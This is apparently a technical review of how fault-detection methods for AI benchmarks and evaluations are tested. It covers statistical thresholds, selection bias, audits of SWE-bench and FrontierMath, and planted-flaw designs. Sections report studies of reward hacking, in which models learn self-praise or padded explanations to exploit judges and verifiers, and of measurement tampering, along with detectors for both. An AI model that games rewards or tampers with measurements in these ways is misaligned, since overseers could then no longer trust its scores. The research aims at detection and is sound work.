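The last threshold is 5% divided by the number of regions (the Bonferroni correction). It detects only one or two of the 20 faults. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to automatic deletion or a public accusation. Such a strict threshold makes little sense if people will inspect every flag, because then a false flag wastes only their time.

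The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when regions overlap. Refund requests and refund requests in Spanish share many tasks, so chance tends to push their gaps in the same direction, and together they carry less risk of a false flag than two separate regions would. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (León and Anderson, 2026) addresses this in clinical trials, where researchers search for groups of patients whom a treatment harms. The method simulates thousands of sets of random gaps with the same overlaps as the real groups and records the largest gap in each set. The threshold for a 5% chance of any false flag is the value that only 5% of these largest gaps exceed.

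They applied this to a breast cancer trial with 686 patients. The outcome measure was the *hazard ratio*, the rate of recurrence or death with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a value above 1 means harm. The search found 75 patients who seemed to do worse with the treatment, with a standardised gap of 2.44, well above the 1.645 threshold. But when León and Anderson simulated trials in which the treatment helped every group, with a hazard ratio of 0.75, the 1.645 threshold still produced a false finding of harm in 43% of them. Limiting such false findings to 10% raised the simulated threshold for this trial to 2.73, too high for the 75 patients to be declared a harmed group. León and Anderson describe the evidence of harm in this group as marginal.

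### Why large gaps shrink on a second look

Regions with large measured gaps tend to be ones where chance raised the measurement. In the 200-region example, the regions above 1.645 have an average measured gap of 2.37 but an average true gap of 1.17, because the sound regions among them have a true gap of zero and chance raised the measured gaps of the faulty ones on average. For the ten regions with the largest measured gaps, the average measured gap is about 2.9 and the average true gap is about 1.6. An evaluator who publishes the measured gaps as the size of the fault will overstate it by a factor of about two.

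The opposite happens to the regions she doesn't flag, which look cleaner than they are. Their measured gaps average −0.07, but their true gaps average +0.08 because about seven of them are faulty.

León and Anderson built artificial trials from the breast cancer data, each with one group of patients whose true response they knew. In every setting, the unadjusted estimate overstated the effect by 10% to 110% in the group that the search selected. It also made the remaining patients look better off than they were. In the real trial, the unadjusted hazard ratio for the 75 patients was 2.22, and correcting for selection reduced it to 1.28. The lower bound on the corrected value was 0.63, so the treatment might even help these patients.

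The simplest remedy is to select on one half of the data and measure on the other:

1. Assign each task at random to half A or half B.
2. Using only half A, draw the boundaries of the regions, set the threshold and flag.
3. Measure the gaps of the flagged regions on half B, and report those.

Regions flagged because chance raised their gaps in half A are no more likely to have raised gaps in half B, so the gaps from half B aren't inflated. But each half contains less data, so the noise in each gap grows by a factor of √2. To keep the false-flag rate at 5%, the evaluator has to raise the threshold from 1.645 to 2.33, which lowers the detection rate from 64% to 41%. The flagged regions then have an average gap of 3.1 in half A and 0.95 in half B, and the half B figure is the reliable estimate.

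If she can afford new runs, it is better to choose regions using all the data and then rerun both policies in the 22 or so flagged regions, which costs about a tenth as much as the original measurement. Rerunning the same tasks removes the luck in the policies' behaviour but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark included, so a claim about refund requests in general also needs new refund tasks.

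Suppose we split the data at random many times and keep a region if its gap is positive in both halves in at least 90% of the splits. León and Anderson show that this rule closely approximates the 1.645 threshold. If the full-data gap is *g*, the two halves give about *g* + *D* and *g* − *D*, where *D* is random with the same standard error σ as *g*. Both are positive when *D* is between −*g* and *g*, which has probability 2Φ(*g*/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.90 gives *g* = 1.645σ. Every split reuses the data that made the region look suspicious, so passing the rule adds no independent evidence, and the gap is still inflated.

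León and Anderson's correction also uses all the data. They reweight the patients at random thousands of times, which shifts every group's estimate by a known amount, and repeat the selection each time. The average shift in the group selected each time estimates how much selection inflates the result, and they subtract it. In the simulations, the result was overstated by 10% to 110% before the correction and by −3% to 33% after it. The method is attractive when data are too scarce to split, although some inflation can remain when several groups come close to being selected.

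### How large a region should be

Suppose a fault covers exactly one region of 100 tasks, where the gap averages 2 standard errors. If the evaluator merges this region with three sound ones of the same size, the average gap falls to a quarter and the standard error halves, so the merged gap averages 1 standard error. If she instead cuts the faulty region into quarters, each piece keeps the full gap but has twice the standard error, so its gap also averages 1 standard error. The merged region and each piece therefore have a 26% chance of clearing the 1.645 threshold, down from 64% for the original region. Cutting all 200 regions into quarters would also increase false flags from 9 to 36.

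The best region size is therefore the size of the fault, which she doesn't know. Trying several sizes and keeping the one with the largest gap won't work, because small regions produce extreme averages by chance more often than large ones do.

Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, use a permutation test to choose the size. Their method looks for types of case where decision-makers, such as judges or doctors, disagree. It works as follows:

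1. For each minimum size under consideration, search for the region with the most disagreement and record how much there is.
2. Shuffle the decision-makers across the cases, so that any remaining disagreement between them is due to chance, and run the whole search again. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate how often the shuffled data beat the real data, which is the p-value, and choose the size with the smallest one.

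The shuffled data go through the same search as the real data, so picking extremes inflates both results, and small regions lose their unfair advantage. For a benchmark, the evaluator could toss a coin for each pair of runs to decide whether to swap the candidate and the reference, then repeat the search.

Lim and colleagues tested this on 30 artificial datasets built from people's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The true region contained 21% of the cases, and they tried 11 sizes between 2% and 42%. The chosen sizes centred on the true one. But they used only 40 shuffles per size, so the p-values could change only in steps of 0.025. The smallest of 11 p-values is also too low to report as a significance level, so the chosen region still needs a test on other data.

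They ran such a test on real records of which drug doctors first prescribed to 3,576 diabetes patients. The search, set to find about a quarter of the patients, picked out people with reduced kidney function and one other group. Disagreement in this region was 0.103 in the data used for the search and 0.092 in held-out data. Random regions of the same size averaged 0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Comparing the held-out value with zero would have been misleading, because even random regions score well above zero.

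The rule for choosing the final region matters at least as much as the search method. León and Anderson compared several selection rules in 12 simulated settings in which the treatment harmed a known group. They measured the share of harmed patients that each rule captured and the share of other patients that it correctly left out. The first share is a detection rate for individual patients, who correspond to tasks in a benchmark.

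- Choosing the smallest qualifying group captured only 24% to 36% of the harmed patients.
- Choosing the largest qualifying group captured 84% to 90%, but it correctly left out only 36% to 47% of the others. The selected group was about three times as large as the harmed one.
- Choosing the largest group whose effect was within 20% of the maximum gave a group 1.12 to 1.19 times the right size, and it left out over 90% of the other patients.

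The results followed the same pattern with three different search methods. The largest group has a high capture rate, but it also wrongly includes many patients. If 20% of patients were in the harmed group, capturing 87% of them while wrongly including 58% of the others would give a precision of 27%, only slightly better than the 20% expected from choosing patients at random. With the smallest group, an evaluator could correctly report finding the faulty region while missing two thirds of the tasks that region affects.

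León and Anderson chose the third rule because it did well in these simulations, but they don't claim it is optimal. A different rule might work better for a benchmark with several separate faults.

### Audits that start from failures

The same issues arise in audits of real benchmarks, where the regions are usually single tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

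The 59.4% is the precision of a selection rule, "flag the problems that o3 often fails". It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right, 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The audit alone can't rule out a much higher overall rate, but there's no reason to expect 59.4% among problems that o3 solves reliably.

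Starting from failures also determines which faults turn up. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug in a function for modular roots, but its tests covered three. Both kinds of fault can make correct solutions fail. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be found among the problems that models pass. Applying PatchDiff to those problems led to an estimate that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong.

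The choice of model also affects the detection rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An audit that started from GPT-5.2's failures would have missed any faulty problem that the model solved from memory.

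Wang, Xu and He (2026) labelled all 500 problems for *PAIChecker*, so the detection rate of a failure-based rule can be calculated. They found 68 problems (13.6%) where the bug report and the developers' code change don't match, for example because the change fixes three bugs when the report describes one, or because the change itself later needed repairs.

They then counted how many of 131 agents on the leaderboard had solved each problem. Of the 34 problems that no agent had solved, 14 (41.2%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. Flagging the never-solved problems would have a precision of 41%, three times that of random selection. But the detection rate would be only 21%, because at least one agent had solved each of the other 54 mismatched problems. The rule is useful for choosing which problems to read first, but it misses too many mismatched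 problems to be a good way to clean a benchmark.

The two audits didn't count the same faults. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems among 138, while Wang and colleagues found 68 among all 500, so at least 14 of OpenAI's are missing from the other list. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues generally treated a vague bug report as faulty only if the software's maintainers had asked for more detail or agreed to change it. They recorded just one problem whose tests required exact wording that the report didn't give. The same flags could therefore have quite different detection rates when measured against each list.

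Wang and colleagues also removed the 68 problems and ranked the agents again. Pass rates rose by 2.77 percentage points on average, and 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, most of them by one or two places. Some of these changes in rank would happen after removing any 68 problems, since many agents have similar scores. The changes in pass rate ranged from −0.24 to +4.49 points, which is better evidence that the removal affected agents unevenly.

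Their automated checker, also called PAIChecker, uses several language-model agents to compare the bug report, the developers' discussion and the code. It correctly classified up to 92.12% of the tasks in another programming dataset, SWE-Gym, as matched or mismatched. As in the 200-region example, that figure should be compared with the accuracy of a checker that flags nothing. On a set like SWE-bench Verified, where 13.6% of problems are mismatched, such a checker would be 86.4% accurate.

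### Audits that screen the whole benchmark

After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in more depth. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

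The 59.4% figure is a share of difficult problems and the 30% figure is a share of all tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro is the better benchmark. The table presents the audits on a comparable basis.

| Audit | How tasks reached the reviewers | Faulty share of reviewed tasks | Faults found as a share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, because o3 often failed them | 59.4% | 16.4% |
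| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro, engineers | The same 286 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

SWE-bench Pro looks worse than SWE-bench Verified in the last column, but even that comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Pro filter screened every task while the Verified audit didn't examine 362 problems. Both of OpenAI's Pro figures also count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review examined them in depth.

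The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a lower figure from a separate audit of the whole of SWE-bench Pro, estimating that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tests that let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the reason the engineers gave most often. Taking those tasks out of OpenAI's 34.1% leaves 24.7%, close to the top of the post's range.

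FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had a similar review. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of these errors were real. Epoch then carried out a human review and released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, a total of 147. The removals left 338 problems, so the original set had 350, and 147 of 350 is 42%.

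This 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, so it can be compared with the 34.1% for SWE-bench Pro but not with the 59.4% for the difficult part of SWE-bench Verified. The share was similar across difficulty levels, at 43% of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

The rise from a third to 42% suggests that the early flags missed some errors. If all the early flags were correct, they would cover about 117 of the 147 problems, a detection rate of 79%. This estimate is rough because the review was still under way in May, and the early count covered fatal errors while the final one may include smaller corrections.

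### Sampling the items that nobody flagged

To estimate the detection rate, an evaluator also has to review a random sample of the unflagged items. If she confirms *F* faults among the flagged items, leaves *U* items unflagged, and finds that a share *s* of her random sample is faulty, then

estimated total number of faults = *F* + *U* × *s*.

Dividing this total by the number of items gives the overall fault rate, and dividing *F* by it gives the detection rate.

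In the 200-region example, suppose the 1.645 rule flags 22 regions, and 13 turn out to be faulty. The evaluator then inspects 60 of the other 178 at random and finds two more faults. At that rate, 3.3%, the 178 regions would contain about six faults, making about 19 in total. The estimated fault rate is therefore 9.5% and the estimated detection rate is 68%, compared with true rates of 10% and 65%.

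The estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only two faults. The 95% interval for the fault rate in unflagged regions is 0.4% to 11.5%, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 87%. She could narrow this range by taking a larger sample, or by inspecting a higher proportion of the regions just below the threshold, where faults are more likely. In the second case, she would need to estimate the number of faults separately for those regions and the other unflagged regions, then add the two estimates.

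Adding a sample of this kind to the SWE-bench Pro audit would take little extra work. If the engineers reviewed 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found none broken, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the unflagged tasks are broken, which would put the overall rate of broken tasks between 34% and 36%. If they found ten, the overall rate would be about 40%, and the filter's detection rate would be about 85%.

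The engineers should receive these tasks mixed in with the flagged ones, without labels, so that they judge both kinds by the same standard. Reviewers who know that a filter has flagged every task in front of them may look harder for faults or call borderline cases broken.

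## How the detection methods are themselves tested

To measure a detection method's precision and detection rate, an evaluator has to find out which regions are faulty without relying on the method. Evaluators commonly do this in one of three ways. A fourth design instead measures what happens when people act on the method's flags.

| Design | Gives precision? | Gives detection rate? | Main weakness |
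|---|---|---|---|
| Plant flaws, or use a simulator that computes true values exactly | Yes, for the planted share of faults | Yes, for the planted kinds of fault | Natural faults may be different |
| Ask the benchmark's authors to confirm flagged defects | Yes | No | Nobody checks what the method passed over |
| Have experts review flagged and unflagged regions without knowing which is which | Yes | Yes, as an estimate | Experts overlook some faults, and their time is expensive |
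| Act on the flags and measure the result | No | No | The result depends on the action as well as the flags |

### Planted flaws

An early example comes from *slice discovery*, the search for groups of inputs on which an image classifier makes unusually many mistakes. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, which generates artificial images and trains classifiers to have known blind spots. Each classifier decides whether an image contains a square, while features such as the background and the object's colour vary. A blind spot might be blue squares on a grey background. The test measures what share of the true blind spots a method finds and what share of the groups it reports are not true blind spots.

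Existing methods performed poorly when a classifier had several blind spots at once. The paper therefore proposed PlaneSpot, which reduces the classifier's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence, and groups similar images. PlaneSpot did better than earlier methods on both measures. A test with known answers is also easy to reuse. For example, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) rebuilt SpotCheck with four varying features to compare PlaneSpot with a newer method.

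*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) planted flaws in measurements. One of its datasets consists of short programs that may remove a diamond from a simulated vault. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there, for example by looking for the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. Some programs remove the diamond and also rewrite the description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

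A detector in this test learns from simple programs on which the measurements are always right, and from harder programs whose true answers the researchers withhold. Its training data include no labelled cases of tampering. An evaluator who has a trusted set but no list of faults is in much the same position. The tampering is less realistic, because the researchers wrote it by hand instead of training a model until it learned to tamper.

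### Ten failures planted in simulated users

Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the user, and several evaluation suites score how realistic that simulated user is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested these suites by deliberately introducing ten failures. For example, they told simulated users to pursue a different goal, approve broken work or favour one agent. They replayed real sessions with and without each failure. They counted a failure as detected if, for at least one of a suite's metrics, the 95% interval for the drop lay entirely above zero.

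The researchers' own suite detected all ten failures. Three earlier suites detected six, five and six of them, and none detected favouritism. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for unmodified ones, which is a score inversion.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers built their suite in response to the gaps they had found, so it doesn't test whether the suite detects new kinds of failure. Counting a detection when any metric falls also favours suites with many metrics. If each of the new suite's eight groups of metrics had an independent 2.5% chance of a spurious drop, the suite would flag an unchanged simulator about 18% of the time. Comparing two sets of unmodified replays would show the actual rate of false alarms.

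Detecting a reliable drop in the average is also much easier than picking out individual bad replays. When Zhou and colleagues pooled the five failures that affect a single user's goal, constraints or manner, their best metric separated sound replays from altered ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. A threshold that let through 5% of the altered replays kept only 10% of the sound ones.

One planted failure, which cut the simulator's sessions short, raised some of the new suite's scores. The unmodified simulator took more turns than real users do, so the shorter sessions looked more realistic. The failure still counted as detected because another metric showed that the simulated user had dropped some requirements.

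### Finding when reward hacking began

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors could find the training step at which reward hacking began. A language-model judge scored replies against a written list of criteria, and the researchers added 0.5 to the score of any reply with a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They recorded the scores with and without this bonus to see when the two diverged.

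They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset to the step when the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature were both large enough. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common starting step as the reference, and reported the full range. The range was steps 478 to 492 for self-praise on one dataset, and 301 to 443 for a formatting feature because that behavior developed gradually.

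The detectors had access to the prompts, replies and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The researchers' own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), compares early and late replies, generates a hypothesis about the exploit, and narrows down the step where it began.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Total distance outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
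| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 of 6 |
| Monitor that judges sampled steps separately | 217 on the runs it caught | 172 on the runs it caught | 3 of 6 |

A detector that always output the same step would have a total error of at least 964 steps. All of these detectors had a lower error, so they were using information from the logs. Of RHDA's 120 steps of error, 82 come from the formatting run, where the step it output was still inside the reference range.

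All six runs in this test contained hacking, so the test cannot measure false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would miss nothing. The two runs in which no hacking developed could have served as controls, although two are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant flaws at full strength, while a natural fault may affect only some of the tasks in a region. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by mixing altered replays with sound ones. When every replay involving the favoured agent contained the favouritism, their best metric separated affected sets from sound sets with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.84 with half of the replays altered and to 0.55, hardly better than guessing, with a tenth altered. When the planted flaw was approval of broken work, their population-level metrics separated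 the sets perfectly at full strength but did worse than guessing at half strength.

Planting a flaw can also leave traces unrelated to it. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) made a simulated robot drop a bowl partway through a task and tested seven metrics meant to spot the bad demonstrations. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the limit of 500. Four of the metrics separated the two groups perfectly, but so did the length of the recorded path alone. When Bedi cut every demonstration to 324 steps, the AUROC fell to 0.50 for path length and to 0.44 for one of the four metrics.

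Planted flaws also tend to be isolated and clear-cut. Wang and colleagues gave each run a single bias, whereas a real judge has several that overlap. Polynomaly's labels left out ambiguous policies. Researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, so these tests don't cover any others.

Planted flaws are sometimes harder to spot than natural ones. Some of the tampering that Roger and colleagues wrote is harder to spot than an answer key that contradicts any textbook. The only way to know how planted and natural flaws compare is to test a method on both.

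### A simulator with exact true values

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) planted faults in verifiers and checked whether the faults did damage. In their task, a language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all and determine exactly which features were enough to settle each decision. The true reward compares the features the model cites with the program's result.

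The researchers first measured each faulty verifier's *selection error*, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a small model against each verifier, starting from a true reward of 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
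| The exact true reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Naming the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model learned to exploit the second verifier by padding its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Its score from that verifier reached 0.940 while its true reward fell.

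The verifier with the largest selection error did less damage than the other two faulty ones. Nearly every response named the right decision and so got full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. To predict what a run would do, the researchers needed to know the selection error, whether the verifier gave too much or too little credit, and how often its scores hit the maximum. With that information, they could predict the kind of failure, which recurred in other set-ups. Training with the verifier that encouraged padding did damage in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the damage did not replicate.

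The true values in this test are certain, but the test works only on tasks small enough to enumerate. The main training runs used a 4-billion-parameter model and a single training method, so the damage figures may not apply to other tasks.

### Confirmed defects and blind review

When a tool flags defects in a real benchmark and the benchmark's authors confirm them, the defects are naturally occurring, and the share of flags confirmed is the tool's precision. But this test can't measure the tool's detection rate, because the total number of defects is unknown. BenchGuard's 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench could be half of all the defects there or a tenth.

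A second, independent method allows a rough estimate of how many defects the first one misses. Suppose the first method finds 20 confirmed defects, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first method found ten of the second's 15, so its detection rate is about 67%, and dividing 20 by that rate gives a total of about 30 defects. This calculation assumes that the defects found by one method are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Both methods usually find the obvious defects, so the true total is probably higher and both detection rates lower.

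Blind review of the flagged regions and a random sample of unflagged ones avoids that assumption. The estimate depends on the quality of the reviewers' judgement, so it helps to have several people judge the same cases.

Wang and colleagues checked their reference onsets by hand. Five of them labelled 120 replies from before, around and after the onset of hacking, in random order and without seeing the scores or training steps. They rated the exploit in each reply as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 replies, and at least three agreed on each of the 120. The ratings ranged from absent to dominant for only one reply.

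These reviewers knew which exploit to look for in each reply, so their agreement shows that people can reliably recognise an exploit that has been described to them, but not that they would notice one that hasn't. For a review of a real benchmark, it makes sense to describe the intended behaviour to the reviewers and let them report any departure from it.

### When a better policy makes a good detector look bad

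A test of a detector can also go out of date because the policy has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers tasks with two requirements and a detector that checks only one. In a mathematics test, for example, a response must give the correct answer in the required format, but the detector checks only the format.

Suppose the evaluator has no separate labels for format. She audits the detector by how well its scores separate successful responses from failed ones. Some failures have the wrong format, and others have the right format but a wrong answer. Let *q* be the share of failures with the right format. Then

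audit AUROC = (1 − *q*) × *A*own + *q* × *A*cross.

The detector is designed to separate successes from badly formatted responses, and *A*own measures how well it does this. *A*cross measures how well it separates successes from well-formatted wrong answers, which it isn't designed to do. A perfect format detector has an *A*own of 1. Its *A*cross is 0.5, because it gives every well-formatted response the same score. Its audit result is therefore 1 − *q*/2.

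On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, *q* was 0.16 before training, so a perfect detector would score 0.92. Training taught the model to use the format almost every time, which raised *q* to 0.96 and lowered the perfect detector's score to 0.52. The learned detector's score also fell, from 0.919 to 0.506, although the detector could still recognise badly formatted responses almost perfectly.

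The audit can also rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose detector X is perfect at checking format, while detector Y is less accurate on format but picks up some hints about whether the answer is right:

| | *A*own | *A*cross | Audit at *q* = 0.2 | Audit at *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Detector Y | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

X does better while format errors are common, and Y does better once the policy has nearly eliminated them. The order changes when *q* passes the difference in *A*own divided by the sum of the two differences, which here is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the detector with the best audit result predicts overall success. Such a predictor may be useful, but an evaluator can't use it to identify which requirement a response failed.

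The researchers checked the formula in several settings. In an engine-design task, it predicted a reversal above *q* = 0.64. The observed value was 0.97, and the audit did rank an imperfect detector above an exact one, though only by 0.532 to 0.515. On GSM8K the formula predicted no reversal, and none occurred. The clearest reversal came from comments labelled by emotion, where the audit ranked a detector with a true AUROC of 0.570 above one with 0.679, but the researchers had picked that pair of emotions afterwards to show the effect.

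Acting on the audit did harm in a simulation where the task was to design programs that process heart signals within limits on memory and running time. The researchers started with detectors that recognised violations perfectly. They then simulated a team that retrains a detector on overall success whenever its audit score falls by 0.05, and averaged the results over four combinations of policy model and detector type.

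| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC for violations | 1.000 | 0.719 |
| Selected programs that broke a limit | 14.8% | 17.9% |
| Success rate when choosing from 16 candidates | 53.0% | 49.1% |

Even with training on the correct labels, the AUROC fell to 0.765 in one of the four combinations, because the improved policy produced so few violations to learn from. Mixing in candidates from the older, worse policy kept it at 1.000 in all four. Five of the researchers' six preregistered predictions held. The sixth, that retraining would clearly raise the audit score for one of the policy models, failed.

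These detectors were small, and nobody retrained a language-model judge. The problem also disappears if the evaluator has separate labels for the requirement that the detector checks, although collecting them takes more work as the policy improves. To find 50 badly formatted responses, she would have to label about 60 failures at *q* = 0.16 and about 1,250 at *q* = 0.96.

A method for finding faults in benchmarks can score worse over time even though it works as well as before. Suppose an evaluator grades a method for finding wrong answer keys against a list of all known faults in a benchmark. As the benchmark's developers correct the keys, other kinds of faults make up more of the list, so the method finds a smaller share of them. The evaluator should grade the method only on wrong answer keys, and keep some of the original wrong keys as test cases.

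### Five failures inside an audit

The program that runs an audit can also have faults of its own. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small language models. Their audit edits each question and measures how much the model's score changes. Some edits change only the wording or format, and others change the thing the benchmark is meant to measure, such as which social group a question mentions. The main result is a ratio:

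average change after meaningful edits / the larger average change after superficial edits.

The ratio's denominator can't go below 0.01. Suppose meaningful edits change the score by 0.05 and superficial ones by 0.10. The ratio is then 0.5, which suggests that the score depends mostly on wording. If a programming error stops the superficial edits from reaching the scorer, their measured effect is zero, so the denominator is set to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 5. The benchmark now looks excellent, and someone reading only the ratio couldn't detect the error.

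Li and colleagues describe five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happened in their audit |
|---|---|
| Edits that change nothing | A change to the answer labels never reached the scorer on two benchmarks, although a check of a different file suggested that it had |
| Faulty extraction of answers | A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong |
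| Scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's method | On CrowS-Pairs, which measures social bias, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer |
| Broken pairing | Resampling the original and edited questions separately made the uncertainty intervals too wide |
| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer whichever group is mentioned, so a low ratio could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark |

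Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring errors themselves while repairing the edits that changed nothing. The new scorer used only the model's most probable next words. When none of the possible answers was among them, every measured change was exactly zero. The researchers noticed the error only because they inspected the probabilities after rerunning the audit.

They then assessed all ten combinations of model and benchmark against six checks. None could qualify as confirmed because two of the checks had not yet been implemented, so this result is not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. The list of five is not meant to be complete.

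Their approach complements planting. Planting faults in an audit program shows how many of them a check catches, but someone has to think of the faults first. A record of real mistakes includes some that nobody would have thought to plant, but only those that someone noticed. The first failure in the table can also distort any planted-flaw test. If a planted flaw never reaches the scorer, there is nothing to detect, and the test wrongly counts it as a miss.

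### Accurate flags and useful flags

A more accurate method of flagging faulty data does not necessarily lead to a better result when people act on what it flags. Bedi's robot study measured both the accuracy and the result. The robot learned to put a bowl on a plate by copying demonstrations. Of the 80 demonstrations, 16 were clean and the bowl was dropped in the other 64. Bedi ranked the demonstrations by each of seven metrics and trained a policy on the top 60 from each ranking.

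| Metric | AUROC for detecting bad demonstrations | Success rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper time combined | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Distance to similar demonstrations | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average clean demonstration | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector | 0.440 | 3.3% |
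| Low variation in actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |

The success rate was 3.3% after training on all 80 demonstrations and 93.3% after training on only the 16 clean ones. The most accurate metric helped only a little, far less than one that ranked demonstrations worse than chance.

Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between accuracy and success. Recalculating it from the published figures gives about +0.07, but both values are close to zero. With only seven metrics, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.7, so the study doesn't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. It does provide clear individual cases in which accuracy was a bad guide to success.

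The selection rule partly explains this. Keeping 60 demonstrations when only 16 are clean means keeping at least 44 bad ones, even with a perfect ranking. The result depended on which 20 demonstrations each metric removed, which AUROC doesn't measure. Keeping only the top 16 might have ordered the metrics differently. The study also covers only one task, one defect and three random seeds. Across those seeds, the success rate for the metric based on similar demonstrations had a standard deviation of 41.7 points.

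For a benchmark, the equivalent test is to correct the flagged items and see whether people then make better decisions, such as choosing the model that works better for users. Correcting 50 faulty questions that every model fails would barely change the ranking, while correcting five that affect only one model could reverse it.

### Confirming an error that someone already suspects

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect result that is not a detection rate. The paper studies systems whose training looks healthy while they learn something false. In one experiment, a simulated research program searches a five-dimensional space for the best region and settles on region A, although region B is better. The researchers compared the program's ranking of A and B with the true ranking. This confirmed the error in 19 of 19 runs and raised no false alarms in 19 matched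 runs where A was better.

The researchers screened the runs, chose the two regions to compare, and supplied the true values. Comparing a ranking with the true values can't produce a false alarm, and it will find any error in that ranking. To estimate a detection rate, they would have to test a method on many pairs of regions without telling it which ones the program had misjudged or giving it the true values. Zhang and colleagues say they don't offer a general way to discover unknown errors.

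Once someone suspects a specific error, checking for it is still useful because it shows what to repair. A single new observation near region B corrected the ranking in 13 of the 19 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. For comparison, ten new observations at random locations corrected it in none, which shows that extra data alone was not enough.

### A protocol for testing a detection method

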